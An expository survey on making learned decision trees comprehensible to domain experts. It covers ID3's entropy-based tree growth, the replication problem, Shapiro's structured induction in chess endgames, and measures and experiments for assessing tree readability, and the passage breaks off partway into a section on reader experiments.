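# Making learned decision trees comprehensible to domain experts

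## How decision trees are learned and why they grow too complex to read

A decision tree classifies a case through a sequence of tests on its attributes, which are properties such as a patient's age or whether the black king is in check. Each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which assigns a class. A path is the sequence of tests and answers from the top of the tree to one leaf, and the depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path. People can draw such trees by hand, but since the 1960s programs have also built them from examples whose classes are already known, a process called induction.

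Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, introduces the idea with the question of whether to use an umbrella. Three attributes matter: the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether you are sheltered, and whether you are already soaked. The tree looks like this:

```
Weather?
    dry      -> leave it
    blustery -> leave it
    wet      -> Sheltered?
                    yes -> leave it
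                    no  -> Already soaked?
                               yes -> leave it
                               no  -> use it
```

The tree has three tests, five leaves and a depth of three. Someone standing under an awning in the rain reaches a decision after two questions. The attributes allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and only one of them (wet weather, no shelter, not yet soaked) leads to "use it". This problem doesn't require a computer, but it is small enough to show every step of the program that produced the tree.

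### How ID3 grows a tree

Ross Quinlan developed the program ID3 in the late 1970s from an earlier system by the psychologist Earl Hunt. Quinlan (1986) describes it in full in *Induction of Decision Trees*. ID3 takes a set of classified examples. If they all belong to one class, it makes a leaf with that class and stops. Otherwise it picks an attribute, divides the examples into one subset for each value of that attribute, and repeats the procedure on every subset. The subsets keep shrinking, so the process has to end, at worst with a single example at each leaf. The size of the tree depends heavily on which attribute the program picks at each step.

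ID3 makes that choice with entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain the class of an example is. For a set with p examples of one class and n of the other, the entropy is

I(p, n) = − p/(p+n) · log₂(p/(p+n)) − n/(p+n) · log₂(n/(p+n))

This is 0 when every example has the same class and 1 when the two classes are equally common. In the umbrella example, where one of the 12 combinations is "use it", it is 0.414 bits. The figure is low because someone who always left the umbrella at home would be right for 11 of the 12 combinations.

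The information gain of an attribute is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the subsets after it, weighted by size. Weather splits the twelve combinations into three subsets of four. The dry and blustery subsets contain only "leave it", so their entropy is zero. The wet subset has one "use it" in four, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. Since it holds a third of the combinations, the average is 0.270 and the gain is 0.143 bits after rounding. Shelter makes two subsets of six. One is pure, and the other has one "use it" in six, which gives an entropy of 0.650. The average is therefore 0.325, and the gain is only 0.089. Being soaked has the same gain as shelter, so weather goes at the top of the tree.

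ID3 now has two leaves and one mixed subset of four wet-weather combinations. Shelter and soaking tie in this subset, with an information gain of 0.311 bits each, and Shapiro's tree tests shelter next. That leaves two combinations, one of each class, which soaking separates. Any order of the three attributes would have given three tests and five leaves, but testing weather first takes fewer questions on average. Over the 12 combinations, the average is 1.5 questions, compared with 1.67 for a tree that tests shelter first and then weather.

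Quinlan's own example describes 14 Saturday mornings by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Nine of the mornings are suitable for some activity and five are unsuitable. Outlook goes at the top of the tree because testing it gains the most information, 0.246 bits, compared with 0.151 for humidity and much less for wind and temperature. The finished tree has eight nodes (tests and leaves together) and never tests temperature.

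If no example has a particular value of the chosen attribute, the original ID3 leaves an empty leaf that cannot classify anything. Quinlan thought it better to give that leaf the more common class among the examples at the node above. If two examples agree on every attribute but differ in class, no tree can separate them. Shapiro calls this a clash; either an example is wrong or the expert has to supply another attribute. For large files, ID3 works in rounds. It grows a tree from a random sample, adds some of the examples outside the sample that the tree gets wrong, and grows a new tree from scratch. Quinlan reports that this method found correct trees after a few rounds for up to 30,000 examples with up to 50 attributes.

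### Accuracy, speed and comprehensibility

People may praise a tree for its accuracy, speed or comprehensibility. Accuracy is the share of cases the tree classifies correctly, especially cases it did not learn from. Quinlan grew trees from a random fifth of the examples and tested them on the rest. They classified over 84% of the unseen cases correctly in one complex chess domain and 98% in a simpler one. Speed is how fast a machine can run the tree. Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand the tree and apply it to a case by hand. Shapiro used "brain-compatible" to mean much the same thing, and required that a person be able to do both. In Shapiro's judgment, some programs of the time failed the first requirement and almost all failed the second.

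A tree can easily have the first two properties and lack the third. A machine classifies a case by following a single path, so a well-balanced tree of yes-no questions with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests per case. But a reader usually wants to know something more general, such as when the tree assigns the class "won". To learn that, the reader has to find every path that ends in "won" and work out what those paths have in common. In *PRISM*, a paper proposing an alternative to ID3, Cendrowska (1987) complains that you must examine the complete tree to learn about a single class.

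High accuracy doesn't ensure that a tree is comprehensible, because accuracy depends only on the tree's answers. Two trees can give the same answer in every possible case and still differ in size and in the order of their questions. Information gain doesn't measure whether a specialist would find a question sensible at that point in the tree.

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that an ID3 tree for a chess endgame ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand, yet was "completely opaque" to a chess master. Quinlan agreed with the general point, writing that experts often recognize little in a tree for their own field. In *Simplifying Decision Trees* (1986), he also questioned whether such opaque structures can be called knowledge, however well they work.

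Size is a large part of what makes learned trees hard to read, but not all of it. Breslow and Aha, in *Comparing Tree-Simplification Procedures*, blame the size and complexity of induced trees for users' difficulty in understanding them. Quinlan's review describes ASSISTANT, a descendant of ID3 built by a Yugoslav group, which grouped the values of an attribute so that each test had only two branches. The trees became smaller and more accurate, but people found them harder to understand. Quinlan attributes this to the grouping of unrelated values and to repeated tests of the same attribute. A tree with few nodes can therefore still be hard to read, although a high node count is a useful warning sign.

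### Where the extra size comes from

Some of a tree's complexity comes only from mistakes in the data. In Quinlan's example of 14 Saturday mornings, all the overcast mornings share a single leaf. If someone mislabels one of them as unsuitable, the tree needs two more tests to separate it from the others, and the smallest tree that fits all the labels grows from eight nodes to twelve.

The gain calculation also lets in noise. An attribute with random values will nearly always show some gain, since the gain is zero only if the classes are in exactly the same proportion in every subset. Low in the tree, where a subset may contain five or six examples, this chance gain can be large. Quinlan first addressed this with a chi-square test, which stops ID3 from using an attribute unless its link with the class is very unlikely to be due to chance. Another defense is pruning, which cuts branches back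 after the tree has grown.

Trees also grow large when their attributes are too primitive for the concept. An expert may have a single idea that takes half a dozen low-level measurements to express, and a tree that can only test the measurements has to repeat those tests wherever it needs the idea. Pagallo's *Learning DNF by Decision Trees* addresses this problem with FRINGE, a program that repeatedly grows a tree, joins pairs of tests near its leaves into new attributes, and grows another tree with the enlarged set. One target concept was true whenever any of ten combinations of conditions held, and the final tree had exactly ten tests, one for each combination. Whether a person could read such a tree would depend on whether the combinations meant anything to them, which FRINGE has no way of checking.

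ID3's greedy choice of tests can also make trees larger than necessary. At each step, it takes the test that looks best and never reconsiders. Hunt's older system looked several steps ahead before each choice, which took considerable computation, and Quinlan gave this up so that ID3 could handle large tasks. He acknowledged that ID3 generally finds simple trees but may overlook better ones. On a task with 551 distinct examples and 39 yes-no attributes, a modified measure of gain produced a tree of 143 nodes, when the smallest tree anyone had found before had 175. The earlier tree's 32 extra nodes came from the method of choosing tests and gave no information about the subject.

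The original measure also has a known bias toward attributes with many values, because splitting a set more finely can never lower the calculated gain. In one medical task, it ranked the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, above attributes that specialists thought were more relevant.

Greedy choice fails most clearly when attributes matter only in combination. Suppose a case is positive if exactly one of A and B is true. Two of the four combinations of A and B are positive and two are negative, so the entropy is 1 bit. Splitting on A alone leaves one positive and one negative combination in each half, so the gain is zero, and the same is true of B. If the training examples are slightly uneven, an irrelevant attribute can show a small gain by chance and end up at the root. The tree then has to test A and B separately on each side of it, which takes seven tests instead of three. Pagallo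 found that larger versions of this problem, known as parity, are hard for ordinary tree induction for this reason. FRINGE solved parity with four attributes but made no significant improvement with five.

Even perfect data and an unlimited search would leave one cause standing, because it lies in the form of the tree. Take a concept that is positive when "(A and B) or (C and D)" holds. A tree for it looks like this:

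```
A?
    yes -> B?
               yes -> positive
               no  -> C?
                          yes -> D?
                                     yes -> positive
                                     no  -> negative
                          no  -> negative
    no  -> C?
               yes -> D?
                          yes -> positive
                          no  -> negative
               no  -> negative
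```

Suppose a case is positive if A and B are both true or if C and D are both true, and negative otherwise. A decision tree that starts with A must include the tests of C and D twice, because a case can fail the first condition in two ways (A is false, or A is true and B is false) and each needs its own copy of the remaining tests. The tree therefore has six tests and seven leaves. Production rules, which assign a class when certain conditions hold, can express the same concept with two rules, "if A and B, then positive" and "if C and D, then positive", and a default of negative. Starting the tree with C would repeat the tests of A and B instead. The repetition occurs because a tree has to test a single attribute first, and the two rules have no attribute in common.

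Pagallo calls this the replication problem. With a third pair, "or (E and F)", the same construction needs 14 tests, and with a fourth it needs 30, while the list of rules grows by only one line each time. The problem also gets worse when attributes have more values. In Cendrowska's version, which keeps the same two rules but gives each attribute three possible values, the simplest tree has ten tests, 21 leaves and five separate paths to the class the rules describe.

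Replication makes the other causes worse. Each copy of a subtree receives only some of the relevant examples, so, as Pagallo points out, the program needs many more examples to choose its tests reliably. With too few, it chooses the wrong tests or stops branching too early.

It can also make a tree expensive to use. Cendrowska gives the example of an optician fitting contact lenses, in which the ID3 tree first tests the patient's rate of tear production. If a patient is older, long-sighted and astigmatic, an optician would know at once from her age and prescription that lenses were unsuitable. The tree still requires the tear test, which takes time and costs her a fee but doesn't change the answer. In a medical system, Cendrowska adds, the unnecessary test might involve surgery.

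### Why builders of expert systems wanted readable trees

Much of this research came out of work on expert systems, programs meant to match a specialist's decisions and explain them on demand. Usually a programmer, called the "knowledge engineer", built one by interviewing the specialist and writing down the rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring this knowledge and using it to explain lines of reasoning among the field's important problems. Acquiring the knowledge proved so slow that Feigenbaum called it the bottleneck.

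Shapiro considers one finished rule per working day adequate progress. At that rate, the largest collections built by interview, which had about 2,000 rules, would each take one person about eight years. By one estimate, a chess grandmaster knows 50,000 patterns. Shapiro concedes that a pattern isn't always equivalent to a rule, but the gap between 2,000 and 50,000 is so wide that the exact conversion hardly matters.

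Even cooperative experts had trouble explaining their skills. In Shapiro's example, a chemical company hires a mass spectroscopist to interpret spectra, but explaining how to do it is a separate skill in which the spectroscopist may have no training. Cendrowska's optician could easily justify any single decision ("her tear production is reduced") but would struggle to write out a complete set of rules. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh concluded from its own tests that the more complex the skill, the less of it the expert can put into words.

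Experts are good at supplying examples, however, because that is how they train apprentices. Induction learns from such examples, and an early trial on soybean diseases strongly supported it. According to Michie, rules from interviews with a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, were right on 83% of 376 new cases, while rules that a program had induced from 307 examples were right on more than 99%. Jacobsen improved the hand-made rules until they reached 93%, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as reference material, which he could do only because he could read them. The program was not ID3, and Shapiro rated the transparency of its rules as reasonable but less than ideal.

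Shapiro argues that professionals will not endorse decisions they cannot question, even those of a system they know to be statistically better than themselves, and that if they do use such a system, they may override it at the wrong moment. The supporting example is the Dutch steel mill Hoogovens, where productivity fell abruptly in 1975 after it installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand how the system made its decisions. They waited until something was plainly going wrong and then intervened too late, and output dropped below that of mills with traditional controls. This is a single, second-hand case that did not involve a decision tree, but the mechanism is plausible. In the survey reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), physicians rated the ability to explain advice among the most important features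 of a medical consultation system.

An unreadable tree avoids the bottleneck but doesn't meet these users' needs. Michie thought a black box was tolerable in some applications, but he worried about cheap, automatically generated, opaque code being used in nuclear power stations or missile warning systems.

Before induction, an expert divides the problem into familiar concepts so that people can follow the tree. The next step is to check whether they can. If they can't, one can prune the tree, turn it into rules, or search for the smallest tree with an acceptable error. If the accurate model is not a tree, one can extract a small tree that imitates it. The last steps are to explain individual decisions without redundant tests and to have the experts correct what is still wrong.

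## Dividing the problem into the expert's concepts: the chess endgame experiments

### A tree that a chess master could not read

Michie's example of an opaque tree comes from the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight. In 1978 he set the problem as an exercise for a graduate class at Stanford, where Quinlan, a visiting professor, decided to try it. The task was to recognize positions in which the knight's side is lost in two ply (a ply is one move by one player), meaning that whatever it plays, the opponent can capture the knight or give checkmate on the next move. A master sees this in a few seconds. Quinlan then tackled positions lost in three ply, in which the rook's side moves first and has to find a move that leaves no defense. Masters can take half a minute over one of these and occasionally get it wrong.

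Quinlan worked out 49 attributes for the harder task, and ID3 grew a tree of 177 nodes from 715 examples in 34 seconds. The tree ran faster than Quinlan's best hand-written program. According to Michie, it was "just a total blackout" to a chess master who looked at it and could make out nothing.

Later accounts are vaguer than Michie's. Gaines, in *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures*, quotes a 1991 retelling by Quinlan that refers to "chess experts" and doesn't name the endgame. Michie's own passage concerns the three-ply tree for rook against knight and mentions a single master. Michie adds that the Edinburgh laboratory saw the same thing repeatedly with other chess material, and that industrial partners saw it in fault-finding for circuit boards and in process control.

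This is thin evidence, because Michie doesn't say what the master had to do with the tree or how long the master spent on it. The difficulty may also come partly from the ending itself. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, studied hand-written strategies for the knight's side of the same ending and found that attempts to make them correct led to a system that was hard to modify and "conceptually opaque". Niblett also found, unexpectedly, that correct play in this ending is difficult even for masters. So rules for rook against knight can be unreadable even when people write them without ID3.

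### The human window

Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that demand no more memory or calculation than a person can manage. In the ending with king and pawn against king, a program can fall outside this range in two ways. A table that stores the result of all 83,622 positions requires no calculation, but nobody could memorize it. A program that stores nothing and searches every line of play would have to consider about seven moves at each turn, to a depth of 38 ply, which is infeasible for both people and computers. A readable program therefore needs a modest number of rules, each requiring a modest amount of work to apply.

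A compact program can still be hard for people to understand. In 1977 D. Beal classified this entire ending with a table of 48 rules. The table was correct and exceptionally fast, but Shapiro describes it as completely opaque to anyone who inspected it.

Shapiro's test of brain-compatibility consists of two questions, which Michie put to experts while a system was under development: does the rule make sense to you, and can you check it in your head? Shapiro wanted to know whether induction could produce a complete and correct rule that also passed this test, for an ending so hard that the chess masters Shapiro consulted thought nobody could ever write such a rule by hand.

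### Structured induction step by step

Shapiro and Niblett published their method in 1982 under the name structured induction. They took the idea from structured programming, in which a programmer splits a large task into small procedures. The steps are:

1. The expert lists the attributes that matter most to the decision.
2. The expert and a programmer decide whether they can code each attribute directly. If they can't, it becomes a subproblem, and the expert lists the attributes that it depends on. They continue until everything at the bottom of the hierarchy is simple enough to code.
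3. Starting at the bottom, the expert gives examples for one subproblem, and the induction program grows a small tree from them.
4. The expert looks for examples that the tree will get wrong. A wrong answer means that the program has to grow the tree again with the new example. If two examples clash, the expert corrects the mistaken one, or adds or redefines an attribute.
5. Once satisfied, the expert gives the tree a meaningful name, and it becomes an ordinary attribute one level up. The top-level tree comes last.

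Shapiro built a tool called Interactive ID3 for this work because experts are poor at writing out a full set of examples in advance. They do better when they concentrate on one aspect of the problem and react to the program's mistakes. A chess expert types in a position, the tool calculates its attribute values, and the expert enters its class. If the example contradicts the current tree, the tool adds it to the training set. If it agrees with the tree but has a new combination of values, the tool sets it aside and checks it against every later tree.

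For the harder of the two experiments, Shapiro added a strict limit of seven attributes per tree and a guideline that the code for each attribute should fit on one screen. One attribute, which tested whether Black could soon attack the square where the pawn would become a queen, grew to 55 lines. Shapiro recorded its value for each of the experts' examples so far, divided the code into meaningful pieces, named them, and had Interactive ID3 grow a tree from them with the recorded values as classes. The new version had 61 lines, but they were divided among five attributes of at most 21 lines each.

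### King and pawn against king

In the first experiment, White has a king and a pawn, Black has only a king, and it is Black's turn. The classes are "White wins" and "draw". White usually wins by getting the pawn to the last rank, where it becomes a queen. The expert was Niblett, who had already written a strategy for playing this ending and proved it correct. A database with the result of every position supplied the classes, so the expert's job was to divide up the problem, choose the attributes and explain clashes. The finished top-level tree has six tests and seven leaves, or 13 nodes:

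```
Can the pawn run?
  yes -> White wins
  no  -> Can White reach the main pattern?
    yes -> White wins
    no  -> Is it a win with a rook's pawn?
      yes -> White wins
      no  -> Is it a win with the pawn on rank 5 or 6?
        yes -> White wins
        no  -> Is it a win with the pawn on rank 7?
          yes -> White wins
          no  -> Does White have two threats that
                 Black can't stop together?
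            yes -> White wins
            no  -> draw
```

A pawn "can run" if it can reach the last rank safely while its own king stays where it is. This is true of 36,958 of the 83,622 positions, so the first test settles 44% of them. In the "main pattern", the white king stands on one of certain critical squares ahead of the pawn, from which White wins no matter whose turn it is. That subproblem covers pawns on ranks 2 to 4, except rook's pawns (those on the edge of the board), which have their own subproblem. Together with the subproblems for ranks 5 and 6 and for rank 7, these groups cover every position exactly once.

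In one position, the white king is on a6, the white pawn on b7 and the black king on c6. The pawn can't run because the black king can step to c7 and guard the queening square, so the first answer is no. The pawn isn't on ranks 2 to 4, on the edge, or on rank 5 or 6, so the next three answers are also no. The fifth answer is yes, because if the black king goes to c7, the white king moves to a7 and supports the pawn as it queens. A reader who doubts that answer can look at the rank 7 tree, which tests only that the subproblem applies, that the white king can force its way next to the pawn, and that the position isn't stalemate.

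The last test in the top-level tree is an attribute that Shapiro had to add later, for a few positions with Black to move. In these positions, Black can stop the pawn from running or keep White from the main pattern, but not both. Niblett's strategy was for positions with White to move, and its five concepts were enough to settle all of those.

The experiment took about six person-weeks, and at least half of that went on exceptions like these in two of the subproblems. For rook's pawns, Shapiro and Niblett needed eight rounds to remove all the clashes, and the number of attributes grew from four to ten. Changing an attribute to fix one clash often caused another. The rank 7 tree needs its stalemate test for only three positions. Without two special-case attributes, the tree for running pawns would have had 13 nodes instead of 17 and still given the right answer in 99.998% of cases. Shapiro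 suggests that for harder problems it may be better to leave such exceptions out of the rule and deal with them in some other way, so that the rule stays inside the human window.

For comparison, Shapiro pooled the attributes from all the subproblems and had ID3 grow single trees without the hierarchy. Varying the settings produced 128 trees, all completely accurate, like the structured solution. The structured solution took 19.1 milliseconds to classify a position, compared with an average of 23.9 for the unstructured trees, only 36 of which were faster.

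### A pawn on a7 against a rook

The second experiment adds a black rook and places White's pawn on a7, one step from queening, with White to move. The classes are "won for White" and "not won". Shapiro found no treatment of this exact ending in the chess books, and at first there was no database either, so people had to classify the positions.

Since the pawn is so close to queening, White wins unless something delays it and Black can take advantage of the delay. Shapiro and two students at the University of Illinois, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, used this idea to divide up the problem. None of them was a strong player. The top-level tree has five tests, and each settles some positions and passes the others on:

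| Test, in order | If yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | won | 21,391 |
| Is there a simple delay to queening the pawn? | not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the queening square? | not won | 36,081 |
| Is the white king in stalemate? | not won | 48 |
| Is there a good "delayed skewer" threat? | not won | 101 |
| None of these | won | 108,434 |

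In a skewer, the rook attacks the king along a line and captures the piece behind it when the king moves away. The "simple delay" test is another tree, which looks for a threat of checkmate, a white king on a8 blocking the pawn, a white king in check, a double attack and a hidden check. Each of the first four conditions has its own tree, and two of those trees lead to further trees. The full set has nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes in total and at most 15 in any one tree.

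The hierarchy follows how the experts think, even where another arrangement would be more logical. A delayed skewer is a kind of delay and probably belongs in the "simple delay" tree. It stayed at the top because Danny Kopec, a US national master and former Scottish champion who joined the project later, preferred it there.

The Illinois team finished its version in four person-weeks. Kopec then supplied three batches of positions chosen to break it, which took another six person-weeks including the repairs. Shapiro saved the trees at each stage and, when a database became available, counted the mistakes:

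| Stage | Total examples | Positions wrong, of 209,718 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois team | 101 | 1,918 |
| Kopec's first batch | 181 | 227 |
| Kopec's second batch | 261 | 69 |
| Kopec's third batch | 364 | 15 |

The first version was therefore 99.085% correct, and most of the effort went into the remaining 0.915%. Some of the experts' own examples had the wrong class, which Shapiro calls a major source of annoyance. These examples eventually clashed with others. The induced trees also revealed an error in the database, whose builders had counted a position as won even though capturing the rook and promoting the pawn leads to stalemate.

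Other people could use the method, though not always as successfully. Robert Reinke, a graduate student, took less than two weeks of part-time work to build trees that recognize when White loses this ending. His trees for the ending with the pawn on b7 were 94.8% correct, well below the accuracy of the Illinois team's first attempt.

### Rules that comment on themselves

Once the database had exposed the last 15 errors, Shapiro corrected them all in two hours. Earlier errors of similar subtlety had taken about twenty times as long. Shapiro attributes the difference to self-commenting, a technique Michie proposed. The expert writes a plain-English question for every attribute and subproblem, and an answer for each possible result. When the program classifies a position, it prints each question as it reaches it and each answer as it finds it, indented to show the level in the hierarchy. The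 expert can see from the printout which answer is wrong.

When White has a king on g8 and the pawn on a7, and Black has a king on c7 and a rook on d4, the full commentary contains 19 questions. Ivan Bratko, a visiting researcher from Yugoslavia, suggested a shorter form that leaves out every test that made no difference to the result. It keeps only the facts that the black king controls the square where the rook will give its double attack, the new queen would not attack the black king, the black king isn't in the rook's way, and the white king is at the edge of the board but not in the pawn's way. Together these facts give Black a double attack that holds up the pawn, so White has no win. If the pawn queens, the rook moves to d8 and attacks the white king and the queen together, and the black king protects the rook there.

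Kopec compared three versions of this explanation and liked the shortest best. He thought it would be fully adequate for an expert user. But this is one expert's opinion of the explanation of a single decision, and it doesn't show that Kopec could have learned the nine trees and applied them unaided.

Self-commenting also exposed a fault that accuracy figures don't show. The experts had supplied an attribute for positions where White is already checkmated, but ID3 left it out because other tests happened to classify those positions correctly. The program therefore correctly classifies a checkmate as "not won", but gives as the reason that the white king is in check or on a8. This didn't trouble the experts at first, since they don't look for checkmate so early in this ending. Shapiro decided that if people were to rely on the explanations, the program had to be right for the right reasons.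 The proposed remedy was to let the expert impose conditions on the tree, such as "the checkmate test must appear", but Interactive ID3 couldn't do this.

A related weakness is that each tree is learned separately, so one tree can repeat a test that another has already made. The tree for a white king in check tests whether White can safely capture the rook. This is a sensible test for such positions, but the top-level tree has already removed every position where White can do that. The second test therefore settles none of the 34,062 positions that reach it.

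### How much the structure contributed

The two experiments compare as follows. "Unstructured" means a single tree grown from the pooled attributes.

| | King and pawn against king | Pawn on a7 against rook |
|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | 83,622 | 209,718 |
| Different combinations of attribute values | 2,412 | 3,196 |
| Training examples, unstructured | 304 | 175 |
| Training examples, structured | 60 | 61 |
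| Average running cost of unstructured trees | higher than structured | 15.5% lower than structured |

(The counts that Shapiro prints beside the individual structured trees add up to slightly more, 62 and 63.)

The drop in training examples to 61 is large, but the experts had to supply 325, not counting duplicates. The 61 are the ones needed to rebuild the finished trees. The unstructured figure comes from a different procedure, in which ID3 picked its own examples from a complete list with correct classes. Some of the saving may also be due to Interactive ID3, which reduced the training set for running pawns from 16 examples to 12 without changing the structure. Shapiro also observed that few of the examples ID3 picked for the unstructured trees meant anything to an expert, which matters more to a reader than the number of examples.

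Shapiro rates the readability of unstructured induction from a database as "poor", structured induction from a database as "good", and structured induction with an expert's examples as "excellent". Nobody tried unstructured induction with an expert's examples. The scores appear to be Shapiro's own judgment, because the thesis describes no experiment in which players studied the trees and then used them to classify positions.

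The difference between "good" and "excellent" is especially hard to interpret because it compares two different endings. In the pawn ending, Shapiro often altered an attribute to fix a single failure, since the database would catch any mistake, and the resulting attributes were cumbersome and hard to understand. In the rook ending, an expert had to be able to criticize each attribute, so it had to stay close to what the expert meant. This is a plausible reason for the difference, and it shows that a short tree can contain unreadable attributes. But the pawn ending also had trees with eight and ten tests, more than the limit of seven that Shapiro set for the rook ending, and any of these differences could explain the scores.

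The structured solution for the rook ending had 108 nodes, more than the average of 95.6 in the unstructured trees, so its total size can't explain why it would be easier to read. It very probably is easier, and if so, the reason must be that a reader can deal with a few nodes at a time and that each group has a name a chess player recognizes.

Shapiro also tried to use entropy to measure how much the hierarchy contributes. Someone who knows only that 129,825 of the 209,718 positions are won has 0.959 bits of uncertainty about each one, all of which a perfect rule would remove. Shapiro took the 61 examples that were enough for the structured solution and had ID3 grow 66 trees from them without the hierarchy. These trees were right about 72.1% of positions on average, not much better than the 62% from always answering "won", and removed only 0.151 bits. Shapiro credits the hierarchy with the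 remaining 0.808 bits, which are 84% of the total.

The figure deserves less weight than its precision suggests. Shapiro concedes that ID3 may be partly responsible for it, because without the hierarchy it had to choose among 36 attributes at once instead of at most seven. The best of the 66 trees removed 0.410 bits of uncertainty, and using that tree instead of the average would reduce the structure's share to 57%. With 175 examples, an unstructured tree removes all the uncertainty, so none of the reduction can be credited to the structure. The calculation therefore shows that the hierarchy helps ID3 learn from few examples, but it doesn't measure how well people can read the result.

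The comparison is also complicated by the fact that all the unstructured trees used attributes that came out of the structured work. Shapiro admits to not knowing how else to have attempted them. This gave the unstructured method a considerable advantage in accuracy, but it may have made its trees look worse to a reader. For example, it seems strange to ask whether a king controls the square of a double attack until you know that a double attack is possible, but an unstructured tree can test this anywhere.

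Shapiro concluded from these experiments that people can handle a decision tree if it is linear and has no more than about seven tests. In a linear tree, each test has an answer that leads directly to a leaf, so there is only one main line to follow. Michie designed a programming language, CDL-1, that accepts only expressions of this kind. The limit seems a sensible rule of thumb, but the rook experiment couldn't have established it, because Shapiro imposed it before starting and never compared the shorter trees with longer ones.

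### Gaines's reconstruction of the rook ending

Later work by Gaines makes it possible to check what the hierarchy added. *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* revisits Shapiro's rook ending with Induct, a program that produces exception graphs (a usual conclusion with exceptions attached) instead of trees. Gaines first replaced each of the nine trees with a small graph, then joined these into one large graph by removing the intermediate concepts. Finally, Gaines had Induct build a graph directly from all 3,196 combinations of attribute values, without the hierarchy.

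The upper part of the direct graph largely matched that of the structured graph, which was built from Shapiro's hierarchy. The main differences were in 53 rare cases, which the two graphs handled through different exceptions. The direct graph also omitted three attributes, of which only stalemate had played much of a role. Even stalemate was almost redundant, since removing its path from the structured graph would have caused just two errors.

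Gaines concludes that the expert's knowledge was still present in the attributes, even though Induct built the graph without the expert or the expert's hierarchy. Someone had already worked out that it matters whether the rook can renew its threat or whether a king is in the way. With those concepts available, a program could find roughly how they fit together. Gaines never gave Induct a list of the squares that the pieces stand on, so it couldn't have found the concepts there. The names of the larger concepts, such as a double attack, also came from Shapiro's experts.

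Gaines disagrees with Shapiro about the original nine trees, finding them "fairly difficult to understand" separately and incomprehensible in combination, and considers the graphs small and comprehensible. (Gaines counts 122 nodes in Shapiro's structure, but the trees printed in the thesis add up to 108.) Gaines didn't test this on readers either. In the paper on comprehensible knowledge structures, Gaines acknowledges that there is no psychologically well-founded measure of comprehensibility and calls for studies with people. No one has run such a study on this ending, so "excellent" and "fairly difficult" are still the opinions of two researchers who each had a method to recommend.

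### Outside chess, and beyond the experts

Michie describes some practical systems that use the same kind of hierarchy. WILLARD, which forecasts severe thunderstorms in the central United States, has 30 small rules in a hierarchy about four levels deep. Its builders used around 140 examples out of some nine million possible situations. Michie says it compared favorably with the national forecasting center on a number of test cases. EARL diagnoses faults in large electrical transformers, and it agreed with the expert whose knowledge it contains in all 30 test cases. Both programs explain their reasoning on demand, but Michie's results measure their accuracy. They show that the method works outside chess, but not how well forecasters or engineers could follow the rules.

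The method always depends on someone who can name the parts of the problem. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, write that human experts still had to invent the intermediate concepts and the basic attributes. They report good progress in automating this work with two programs by Stephen Muggleton, DUCE and CIGOL. They wanted such programs for problems so complex that no expert has adequate concepts for them, and chose the ending with two bishops against a queen as a likely example. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of its longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public.

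## Testing whether people can follow a tree

Shapiro and Gaines disagreed about the readability of the same nine chess trees, but neither had asked any players to use them. The obvious test is to give people a tree and a task, then count their mistakes. Several research groups have done this since 2011. They mostly used small trees, and their readers were students or paid online volunteers.

### Measuring the tree

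A program can compute some measures of comprehensibility from the tree alone. The usual ones are the depth and the numbers of leaves, nodes and different attributes. The umbrella tree has a depth of three, five leaves, eight nodes and three attributes.

These counts weight a rarely used branch the same as a common one. Average path length corrects for that. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) defines it as the average number of tests a case goes through before the tree makes a prediction. For the umbrella tree it is 1.5, as before, whereas a plain average over its five paths would be 2.

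Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, propose two related measures:

c₁ = Σ wₗ · dₗ

c₂ = Σ wₗ · Bₗ

Both measures are sums over all the leaves. For each leaf l, dₗ is the number of tests on the path to it, Bₗ is the total number of branches at those tests, and wₗ is a weight. If every weight is 1, the umbrella tree has a c₁ of 10 and a c₂ of 25. If each leaf's weight is its share of the cases, c₁ is the average path length, 1.5, and c₂ is the average number of possible answers a reader has to look through per case, 4. A hospital might instead give extra weight to the leaves for an urgent diagnosis, so that trees with short paths to that diagnosis score better.

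### Measuring the reader

Experiments with readers can measure whether they answer correctly, how long they take, how confident they are, how hard they find the question and which of two trees they prefer. An answer counts as correct in these experiments if it agrees with the tree. A reader who follows every branch properly and reaches a wrong diagnosis has therefore understood the tree, even though the tree is wrong.

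The results depend heavily on the task. The main ones are:

- **Classifying a case by hand.** It is raining and you are under an awning, so do you use the umbrella? The reader follows one path.
- **Explaining a decision.** Under the awning, the weather and the shelter settle the matter, and it makes no difference whether you are already soaked.
- **Saying what change would alter the result.** If you are still dry, stepping out from under the awning changes "leave it" to "use it". If you are soaked, it changes nothing. The reader needs at least two paths.
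- **Finding an error.** The reader has to compare the tree with some outside knowledge, and the mistake could be in any branch.
- **Comparing two models.** To decide whether two trees always agree, the reader may have to work through every path in both.

Shapiro's two questions to experts, whether a rule makes sense and whether they can check it in their heads, cover parts of several of these tasks. But experts can answer yes to both questions without showing that they can do any of the tasks.

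### Which properties of a tree slow people down

Piltaver's group ran the most detailed of these experiments on the trees themselves. The 98 questions were about trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammal, reptile and insect. The researchers took the animals from a public data set of 101 species and other types, chosen because it requires only elementary biology. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and were two to seven tests deep. Of the 69 people who took part, 52 answered every question: 26 students, 19 people with doctorates in data mining and 7 other computing specialists. Each of them practiced every task first, and the question order varied from person to person.

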